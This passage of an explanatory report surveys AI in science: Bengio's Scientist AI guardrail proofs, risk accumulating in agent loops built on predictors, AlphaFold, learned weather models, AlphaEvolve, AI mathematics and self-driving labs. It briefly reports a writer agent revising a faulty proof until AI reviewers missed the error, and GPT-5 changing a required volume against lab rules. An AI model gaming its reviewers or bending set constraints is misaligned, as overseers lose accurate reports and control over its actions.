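In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. To steer the number to +10, a predictor would have to push it up when it is below +10 and down when it is above. But +10 and −10 are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes towards one must push equally towards the other, and it can't target either one. This protection depends on the symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues point out that it doesn't stop a predictor from steering towards zero, which is its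 own mirror image.

### What the safety proof covers

The guardrail, a check on harm, compares the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer with the probability if it gives no answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Raising the risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by about 0.70. If the increase reaches a limit *α*, the system withholds the answer.

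Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of harm above a chosen threshold. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They sort randomly initialised Predictors into bands with similar training scores. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* is at most one in a billion and *C* is at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

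The proof is short, and the substantive argument is about whether *R* and *C* are small. For *R*, the paper gives the example of a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper presents this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

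But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A Predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation would probably miss it in every conversation, so 10,000 errors might all come from one flaw. Bengio and colleagues accept that dangerous Predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training score. They also say that nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly in practice. Tests could show that *R* is too large but couldn't certify that it is small.

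In an appendix, they answer the objection that a competitive AI has to run experiments, use tools and adapt as it goes. They reply that the component that must stay honest needn't be the one that acts. People or scaffold code can search the literature and run simulations, then give the Predictor the results only as information. Tool use is acceptable if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate and doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world.

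This shows that a predictor can contribute to active research, but not that the combination would keep up with an agent trained by acting. The paper does not cover the design of a Scientist AI with tool use or the safety of any agent that people build around the Predictor. The proof also excludes misuse, honest errors from too little data or computation, and groups of interacting Predictors.

The paper describes requirements for a system but reports no measurements of a working one. It gives no finished algorithm for rewriting the data, and its accuracy results hold only in the limit of enough data and computation. Nobody can yet say whether a Scientist AI would answer questions as well as an ordinary language model.

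### When the parts add up to an agent

Suppose the Predictor works perfectly, and the battery company writes a short program around it. The program collects a thousand suggestions for what to do next and uses the Predictor to estimate how likely each one is to give the company a better electrolyte by spring. It carries out the suggestion most likely to succeed, adds the result to the context and starts again.

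Although the Predictor has no goal and only answers questions, the whole system meets all three of Miehling and colleagues' conditions for functional agency. If the suggestions can cover any kind of work, the system is the project agent from the first section. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule out using the Predictor inside an agent. Drexler's report likewise lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in collections of services as a topic for further study.

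Small risks can accumulate in such a loop. Suppose *α* is 0.01 and the system takes 500 actions, each raising the log-odds of some harm by just under *α*. If the increases add up, the total is about 5, which multiplies the odds by nearly 150. The probability of harm could then rise from one in a million to roughly one in 7,000, even though the guardrail correctly approved every action. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions. That requires knowing how the risks combine, which they leave to the system's builders to work out.

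Searching for the best action creates another problem if the Predictor is imperfect. Among a thousand suggestions, the one with the highest score is likely to be one that the Predictor overrates. The guardrail will also pass some dangerous suggestions because the Predictor underestimates their danger. Even if training gave the Predictor no tendency towards harmful errors, a program that repeatedly chooses the highest-scoring action will tend to select actions that the Predictor's errors favour.

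Some useful limits remain. The company can read the goal in the program's code instead of trying to infer it from a network's weights. It can decide how much money the program may spend, which accounts it may use and when it must stop. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so any continuing plan has to be stored somewhere people can inspect.

How well these limits work depends on which actions are permitted. If the program can only choose mixtures for the robot to test, it is no different from the optimiser, and the worst it can do is waste a week of testing. If it can hire contractors or run code on other people's servers, stopping it on Friday doesn't stop the work it has already started elsewhere.

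## Scientific prediction and machine-checked search

Some of the most useful AI systems in science change nothing outside the computer. They include predictors, as well as search programs that propose answers and keep the ones that score best on an automatic test, called an evaluator. Both are bounded systems, and in some fields they already do better than any person. Mathematics is a harder case, because some of the most striking results of 2026 came from AI systems that worked on one problem for hours or days.

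### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take years. AlphaFold, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

The program first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines these clues and outputs a position for every atom, with a confidence score for each part of the chain.

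In a blind test in 2020, the organisers gave competing teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom.) AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and biologists generally regard a score of 90 as comparable with experimental results.

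AlphaFold owed much of this to earlier experiments, because it learned from a public archive of about 170,000 structures that biologists had built up over five decades. Biologists still run experiments, and *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) concludes that AlphaFold helps structural biologists at particular stages of their research without replacing their expertise. In X-ray work, for example, the detector records how strongly a crystal scatters the rays but misses other information needed to reconstruct the shape, and a predicted structure can serve as the first guess. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) cites several programs for this purpose, as well as a study that combined predictions with experimental data to model the human nuclear pore, the gateway between a cell's nucleus and the rest of the cell. Such studies show that AlphaFold contributes to later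 discoveries, but not how many of them biologists would have made without it.

A drug company with a good prediction of a protein's structure still has to find a molecule that binds to the protein and test it in patients. An agent might take over more of that work, but it has no obvious way to make the predicted structure more accurate without running new experiments.

### Learned weather forecasts

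A weather forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, including the temperature, wind and humidity at points around the globe. Traditional models then use the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. A learned model, such as DeepMind's GraphCast, instead learns its rules from records of past weather. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that such a model learns to step from one recorded state to the next, and forecasts by stepping forward repeatedly from its own last prediction. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps.

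The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put a learned model called AIFS into daily use in February 2025, alongside its physics model. According to ECMWF (2025), an AIFS forecast takes about a thousandth of the energy of one from the physics model. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables, at ranges of up to 15 days. AIFS can also forecast rain up to a day further ahead than the physics model with the same accuracy.

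AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones much better than the physics model does, but it tends to underestimate their strength. Its grid is coarser, at 31 km against 9 km, so forecasters still need the physics model for fine detail.

Early learned models also made the weather too smooth. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town or a beach 100 km up the coast. A model that learns to minimise its average squared error will predict a blurred storm between the two. ECMWF's newer version makes 51 forecasts at a time, and its training scores them as a group:

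score = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

The first term is the average distance between a forecast *X* and the outcome *y*, the second is half the average distance between two randomly chosen forecasts, and a lower score is better. The score is 50 if every forecast puts the storm halfway along the coast, but 50 − 25 = 25 if half put it at the town and half at the beach. The training therefore favours a model that forecasts both possibilities, which is more useful to whoever must decide whether to evacuate the town.

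AIFS also depends on the kind of physics model it outperforms. Pinnington (2026), a scientist at ECMWF, describes its training record, ERA5, as a blend of observations and physics covering more than 50 years. ECMWF is developing another model that forecasts directly from observations. Its scientists have also added physical constraints to AIFS by hand, such as a rule that rainfall can't be negative. Chantry (2025), in *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, reports that these substantially improved its rain forecasts.

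A program that chose where to launch the next weather balloon might improve the forecasts further. This is the same kind of narrow choice as picking the next salt concentration to test, and a bounded system can make it.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

Google's data centres run jobs that need different amounts of processing and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, that capacity is wasted. Google used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines.

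*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as a generator and an evaluator that work on a growing collection of programs. The steps are simple:

1. A person writes a description of the problem, a crude program that solves it badly, and the evaluator. For the data centres, the evaluator was a simulator that used records of past jobs.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and asks a language model to modify them.
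3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. Programs that work and score well join the collection. AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, for instance by keeping separate groups, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas.
5. The loop returns to step 2 until somebody stops it.

Google DeepMind reported that the resulting rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The rule was also short, readable code, so engineers could inspect it before using it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the same loop to software that computes on encrypted data using Google's own chips.

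AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices, using 48 multiplications. The method taught in school takes 64, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The new method also works for complex numbers. It saves only about 2% over Strassen's, but mathematicians had looked for a better method for over 50 years, and anyone can check the new one by multiplying it out.

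AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that ran a similar loop on short functions. FunSearch's main success was finding a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three on a line, where the previous record was 496. The approach no longer depends on Google, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

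AlphaEvolve is a bounded system, although developers call such systems agents. People choose the problem, the language model only proposes code, and ordinary scaffold code determines when to call the model and which proposals to keep.

Specifying the problem can take people much longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining the goals they gave to AlphaEvolve, because some constraints became clear only after they saw early results. If the battery company forgot to score its van's battery pack on crash safety, the search would soon remove the crash protection.

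### When no program can score the answer

Suppose the battery company needs to try 10,000 electrolytes. With a simulator that takes one second per mixture, the search finishes in under three hours. If each test means charging and discharging a real cell for six months, the search takes five years, even with 1,000 cells running at once. The company could score each cell after a week instead, but the search would then favour mixtures that do well in the first week, whether or not they last six months.

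For other work, such as explaining why a battery fails or planning next year's research, no instrument gives the answer and no program can reliably score the results. People can judge them, but not thousands of times a day. Much of mathematics has the same problem. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that only expert review could really establish whether such proofs were right.

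Developers can use another language model as the judge, but the search can exploit its mistakes. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a Google system where some AI agents write mathematics and others review it. When the writer couldn't repair a faulty argument, it occasionally kept revising until the reviewers no longer noticed the error.

Lean, a programming language for proofs, is much more reliable. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so a mathematician only has to trust the checker and make sure the theorem is stated correctly at the start. But writing a Lean proof can take a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of a geometry result from an OpenAI model. The ordinary proof ran to 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem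 that the paper could cite.

### Whether specialised models keep their lead

In 2024, specialised systems led in competition mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry paired a small language model with a program for geometric deduction and solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems. DeepMind also used reinforcement learning to train AlphaProof to write proofs in Lean. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

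The lead lasted about a year. In 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. A member of the Lean community (2025) noted on its forum that OpenAI's model worked without tools, internet access or Lean, and had about as much time as the students. The model's developers told Scientific American that letting it think for hours instead of minutes had brought surprising gains.

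In weather forecasting, unlike in mathematics, specialised models still lead so far. People write mathematics as text, which general-purpose models learn from anyway, whereas one snapshot of the atmosphere for a forecasting model can contain tens of millions of numbers. ECMWF therefore runs a specialised learned model and a physics model. Biologists also still seem to use AlphaFold and its specialised successors for protein structure. These leads may not last, since a developer could train a general model on weather records or protein structures too. But it would have little reason to do so while a small specialised model does the job cheaply.

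A general-purpose model can also call a specialised one. A biologist might ask a chatbot about a protein, and the chatbot could run AlphaFold and explain the result in plain English. The accuracy comes from AlphaFold and the breadth from the chatbot, and neither system needs a goal that lasts beyond the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that their own system could use AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve in a similar way, although the version they tested calls neither.

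### What longer runs added in mathematics

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, ran the clearest test in 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked 68 important unsolved problems that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It could write code, delegate to sub-agents and consult a library of papers, but had no internet access. It had to produce a Lean proof or disproof that passed an automatic check.

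A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved three more problems, and every solution to them cost more than the original $300 limit. All 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

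A different model seems to have helped more. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, including many whose solutions OpenAI released together in early October. OpenAI's solutions came from an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has run under Epoch's limits, so the cause could be a better model, more computing or a better way of using the model.

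Epoch's runs were bounded because people had fixed Astra's task, tools, budget and deadline. Within those limits, Astra had a lot of independence and chose its own steps for 15 hours.

Google's AI co-mathematician had looser limits. A coordinating agent divides a project among other agents, which search the literature, write code, attempt proofs and review each other's work. A mathematician normally works out the goals with the system and can step in at any time. Epoch tested it without that help on FrontierMath Tier 4, another set of very hard problems. It solved 23 of 48 (48%), while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had scored 19%.

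Some of that gain probably came from extra computing. The co-mathematician had 48 hours and no limit on the text it could generate, while Epoch's usual tests have a strict limit. Examples from Google's internal tests suggest that the longer process helped too. In one, the system turned a tiling question into a logic puzzle and solved it with code it had written and tested. In another, it looked up the exact wording of a theorem that the simpler systems had recalled only partly. A scaffold can handle ordinary research tasks like these for a problem that someone else has chosen.

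Human help could add still more. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, asked the system about an open problem in group theory. It wrote a proof, but one of its own reviewers found a gap. Lackenby read the criticism and saw how to fill the gap, which completed the proof. He thought the system worked best for people who already know the field, and Zheng and colleagues say some other users found it less helpful.

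### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so it published work on roughly one in eleven. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI put the model's most famous earlier result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, at 88 hours, plus 17 for formalisation and checking.

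Nobody yet knows how many of the 722 manuscripts are correct. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a wrong sign that ruined an argument in one paper and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew those three papers and revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres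 estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A valid Lean proof may not match the paper published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team found such a mismatch between the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result and OpenAI's accompanying paper. Anders Hansen, who led the team, still thinks the code proves a solution. The model may have produced two different proofs.

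On October 26, OpenAI claimed three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. Such a proof is half of another famous prize problem. A critical blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, says the official problem description does not accept the weak kind of existence proof that OpenAI produced unless it also establishes further properties. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, adds that the outside assessments of this material mainly check that the Lean code agrees with the written claims. If the critic is right, Lean may have checked a valid proof of a weaker theorem than the prize requires.

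The model may also have chosen some of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that a few of the problems were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did some of the open-ended work that people do when they use AlphaEvolve, though only within mathematics.

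### Whether this work requires general agency

Scientific prediction doesn't require general agency in any of the four senses. AlphaFold and AIFS predict accurately and quickly, and save labour, without choosing any actions. A general agent that needed a protein structure or a weather forecast would do best to call them.

The best argument for adding a general agent to search against an evaluator is that it could reduce human labour. Experts spent months turning vague aims into goals that AlphaEvolve could use, and a general agent that did this well would save much of that work. It would also save elapsed time where setup takes longer than the search. The search doesn't need a general agent to make its results possible or more accurate, and it already runs without waiting for people.

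In mathematics, Epoch's runs show that AI can solve at least some important open problems within limits fixed in advance. Longer independent work probably improves accuracy, as the rise from 19% to 48% suggests, but people had chosen those problems too. A general agent could save more human labour by choosing problems and following up its own results. Mathematicians would still have to check the results, and they already have 722 manuscripts to read. An agent that found its own problems would add to that backlog unless it also made its proofs much easier to check.

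## Automated experimentation

A program that searches for algorithms can test thousands of candidates overnight, because each test is only a computation. In experimental science, somebody has to mix the chemicals, run the instrument and wait for the result. A self-driving laboratory automates most of this work. A program chooses each experiment based on earlier results, and robots carry it out. The electrolyte optimiser in the first section is a small example. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) lists others that grow carbon nanotubes, coat thin films or make inorganic compounds.

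### One step of the loop

Most of these laboratories repeat the same five steps:

1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome of each experiment the laboratory could run next. It gives both a mean and an uncertainty.
2. A rule turns these predictions into scores, and the program picks the experiment with the highest score.
3. Robots prepare the sample.
4. Instruments measure it, and software converts the signal into a number.
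5. The program adds the number to its data and returns to step 1.

Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe this method, Bayesian optimisation, as the most widely used way to choose the next experiment. A common rule for step 2 is expected improvement, which estimates how far the next result will exceed the best one so far, on average. A worse result counts as zero, since the laboratory can always keep its old mixture. If the model's predictions follow a bell curve, the formula is

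EI = (*μ* − *b*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *b*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the predicted mean, *σ* is the uncertainty (as a standard deviation) and *b* is the best result so far. Φ(*z*) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of *z*, and φ(*z*) is the curve's height at *z*.

Suppose the best electrolyte so far has a conductivity of 10.0. Mixture A is a small variation on it, and the model predicts 10.2 with an uncertainty of 0.2. Mixture B contains a solvent that the robot has hardly tried, and the model predicts 9.8 with an uncertainty of 1.0.

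- For A, *z* is 1, so EI = 0.2 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.242 = 0.22.
- For B, *z* is −0.2, so EI = −0.2 × 0.421 + 1.0 × 0.391 = 0.31.

The program therefore tests B. A is twice as likely to beat the current best (84% against 42%), but it can't beat it by much, while B has about a one-in-nine chance of reaching 11. If B conducts only 9.1, the model lowers its predictions for similar mixtures and reduces their uncertainty, and the program will probably test A next.

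People define the problem that this calculation solves. Torresi and Friederich note that standard Bayesian optimisation relies on a fixed workflow, a clear set of variables and a measurable objective. The battery company has to choose conductivity as the objective, allow the robot to vary two salts and three solvents, and limit the heater to 60 °C. The program can't detect that a slightly less conductive mixture would last twice as long unless somebody adds lifetime to the objective.

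More elaborate rules for choosing experiments leave people with more to decide. The rule in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds to an experiment's score for what it would reveal about competing theories, then subtracts for its cost and risk. People have to set the weights, including how much danger to accept for a better electrolyte.

Torresi and Friederich relax the fixed workflow by letting the program act on measurements it takes along the way. For example, a robot could check a mixture's viscosity and throw out an unsuitable mixture before building a cell with it. This saves time, but people still list the workflow's stages.

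### Robot scientists and the A-Lab

Ross King and colleagues described an early robot scientist in *Nature* in 2004. It worked out what yeast genes do by growing strains that each lacked one gene. It chose experiments about as well as human volunteers did, and its choices cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

By 2009, a robot named Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which yeast genes carry the instructions for 13 enzymes. Ross King's team supplied the model of yeast metabolism that Adam reasoned from. A later robot, Eve, screened chemicals for use against tropical diseases and helped show that triclosan, an ingredient in some toothpastes, blocks an enzyme that malaria parasites need.

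The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as combining computer predictions, knowledge from the literature, active learning, robots and automatic measurement. For their 2023 study in *Nature*, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues took 58 target compounds from databases of materials that calculations predicted would be stable. Models trained on published recipes suggested how to make each one. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then an X-ray instrument recorded a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. If software estimated that the target made up less than half of the product, a program chose another recipe.

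The A-Lab paper reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described them as novel. The first recipes produced 35 of the 41, and the closed loop produced the other six.

In a 2024 critique in *PRX Energy*, Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They considered its automatic analysis of X-ray patterns unreliable. The calculations behind its targets also assumed that each kind of atom has its own place in the crystal, but in real materials two metals often share places at random. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

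Ceder's group replied that the study was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and agreed that a person could analyse the X-ray data more thoroughly. It stood by its claim to have made the compounds. The reply is a reasonable defence of the robots, which ran for 17 days and improved on some failed recipes, but it doesn't show that the compounds were novel. The loop depended on automated analysis of the X-ray data, which was its weakest part. Fixing this doesn't require general agency, because a crystallographer could check 41 patterns in far less time than it took to build the laboratory.

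### Putting a general-purpose model in the loop

Bayesian optimisation starts with only the chemical knowledge its designers build in. Language models are trained on a great deal of chemistry text, so several groups have tried using them to choose the experiments.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the largest trial, which they announced in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). In cell-free synthesis, biologists make a protein in a tube with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of growing it in live ones. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, each in four copies, for Ginkgo's robots to make and measure. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures.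 The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report, and the yield was 27% higher.

Only part of the saving came from GPT-5's choices. By the paper's figures, a litre of the cheapest mixture cost about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the earlier one. Most of that difference came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, and the standard protocol, not GPT-5, set those amounts. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that worked well with the smaller amounts, and the higher yield accounts for roughly half of the saving per gram. Smith and colleagues took the earlier mixture's performance from its published report and did not test the two mixtures side by side.

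People kept tight bounds on the project. Ginkgo staff wrote all the robot protocols, and a checking program rejected any plate that broke the rules on layout, controls, volumes or available ingredients. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to change the required volume of a buffer to make room for more ingredients, and the mixture exceeded the permitted total. Staff then updated the checker. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well.

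The paper reports no run with a standard optimiser. This is a serious gap, since biologists had already used active learning on the same kind of reaction, and nearly 30,000 tests would give any adaptive method plenty of data. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) compares Bayesian and agentic optimisers, but on a small colour-mixing task where a model's knowledge of biochemistry is of no use.

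GPT-5 suggested more than 20 ingredients that weren't on its list, which an ordinary optimiser can't do, and several ended up in the best mixtures. Some of its suggestions anticipated important ingredients in the rival $698 recipe before the researchers showed it that paper. In the fourth round they gave it the paper, internet access and data-analysis tools, and the results improved sharply. But staff had also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract just before that round, so it's impossible to tell how much the tools contributed.

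FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, gave its system Robin a more open task in 2025, which was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin combines AI agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. It proposed making certain cells at the back of the eye better at clearing debris, suggested an assay to measure this, and listed drugs to try. People ran the assay, and Robin analysed the results and suggested more drugs. One of these, a glaucoma drug called ripasudil, did well in the assay. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before, though biologists had already studied drugs of the same type in these cells. The test used cultured cells, so it does not show that ripasudil would work in patients.

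FutureHouse's commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, released Kosmos later that year. A scientist gives it a data set and a broad objective, and it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. It does no laboratory work. Its developers reported that it reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Independent scientists judged 79% of a sample of its statements accurate, including about 86% of those about data analysis but 58% of those that interpreted several findings together.

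| System | Who chose the question | Who handled the samples | Who judged the result | Comparison with a standard optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | The two companies | Robots, with staff preparing and loading materials | A fluorescence reader, then staff retesting the best mixtures | None reported |
| Robin | Staff chose the disease, Robin the approach and the drugs | People | A cell assay, which Robin analysed and staff reviewed | None reported |
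| Kosmos | Scientists, who supplied the data | Nobody, since the data already existed | Independent scientists | Not applicable: it ran no experiments |

An optimiser would have been poorly suited to Robin's task, because someone would first have had to choose the assay and list the drugs, which was most of the work. The Ginkgo project, by contrast, had a price to minimise and a known set of ingredients. An optimiser might have done as well there if a biologist had suggested additions, but it would take an experiment to know.

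### Repairing an assay

In the first round at Ginkgo, supposedly identical mixtures on the same plate sometimes varied in yield by more than 40%. GPT-5 noted this in its notebook entries. Ginkgo staff then tested the stock solutions by hand and found that some were hard for the machine to dispense accurately and others formed solids. They diluted several, replaced one ingredient with a shorter-chain version and made another solution much more alkaline. The typical variation fell to 17%.

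No optimiser would have made these repairs, because the concentrations of the stock solutions weren't among its variables. A general agent might have suggested them, but somebody still had to look at the bottles. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says that a good student does fiddly one-off tasks almost by instinct and that, from what he has seen, laboratory robots aren't close to managing them.

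Mistakes are also more dangerous in a laboratory than in a language model's text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a false sentence is undesirable, but a wrong command can break equipment or hurt someone. That is a good reason to keep a checker like Ginkgo's between the model and the robots, even when the model rarely makes mistakes.

### Judging whether a result is worth having

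An experiment in AI research is usually a program, so an agent can run it without a robot. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore used AI research to test the rest of a researcher's job. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for computing, and full access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had spent months on the same question graded the result.

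The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Most of the problems came from poor judgement. The agents proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but then tested them on small data sets they had picked by hand or made up. When the ideas failed these weak tests, the agents reported the failure as a finding. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of review. Many of their criticisms matched what the human reviewers said later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent.

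Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all of the same failures. But the sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have favored their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better.

A researcher who read the agents' notes after ten hours could have corrected these failures in perhaps an afternoon, by telling the agents to use real data and return to the harder aim. The study therefore supports having agents do the engineering while people choose the direction, which keeps much of the saving in labour. It doesn't show that agents will always lack this judgement, and it didn't test whether they can pick good problems, because the human authors had already picked them.

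### Noticing what nobody asked about

Some discoveries begin when a scientist notices something odd in data collected for another reason. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (September 2026), Anthropic claimed that its Claude models had made a discovery this way, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

The agents searched genetic databases for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary software can do such searches, but Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that it sorts genes by features listed in advance and misses unusual features that aren't on the list. Scripps News reports that 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected 3,500 of the enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent found an unusual repeating stretch of DNA next to an enzyme's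 gene and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic's biologists then analysed and tested the find. Nobody yet knows what the system does in nature or whether it has a use.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript with Claude while using it for his work. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic denied training Claude on users' conversations and said its biologists had no access to them.

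According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed credit for recognising the repeating array and a second protein that goes with it. Mestre says his group had found both more than a year earlier.

Mestre accepts that he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's scientists started the agents with five example enzymes and haven't described the exact prompts they used. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

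If none of Mestre's work was in the model's training data, the case is decent evidence that agents can notice unplanned things at a scale no person could match. If some of it was, the agent may have recognised something it had already read about. Publishing the prompts and the full record of the run would help outsiders judge how much direction the agents had, but not what was in the training data. Mestre's work suggests that people with ordinary tools could make the discovery. The agents' advantage was speed, since Anthropic says an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis. They worked within fairly tight bounds: one database, less than a day, and a report to a human at the end.

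### Breadth, adaptivity and waiting

Once people have set the goal and listed the options, a system only needs to adapt to earlier results to choose the next experiment. An early robot scientist chose yeast experiments this way in 2004, and the A-Lab used the same approach to fix six failed recipes. Nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose model chooses experiments better than a standard optimiser with the same number of tests.

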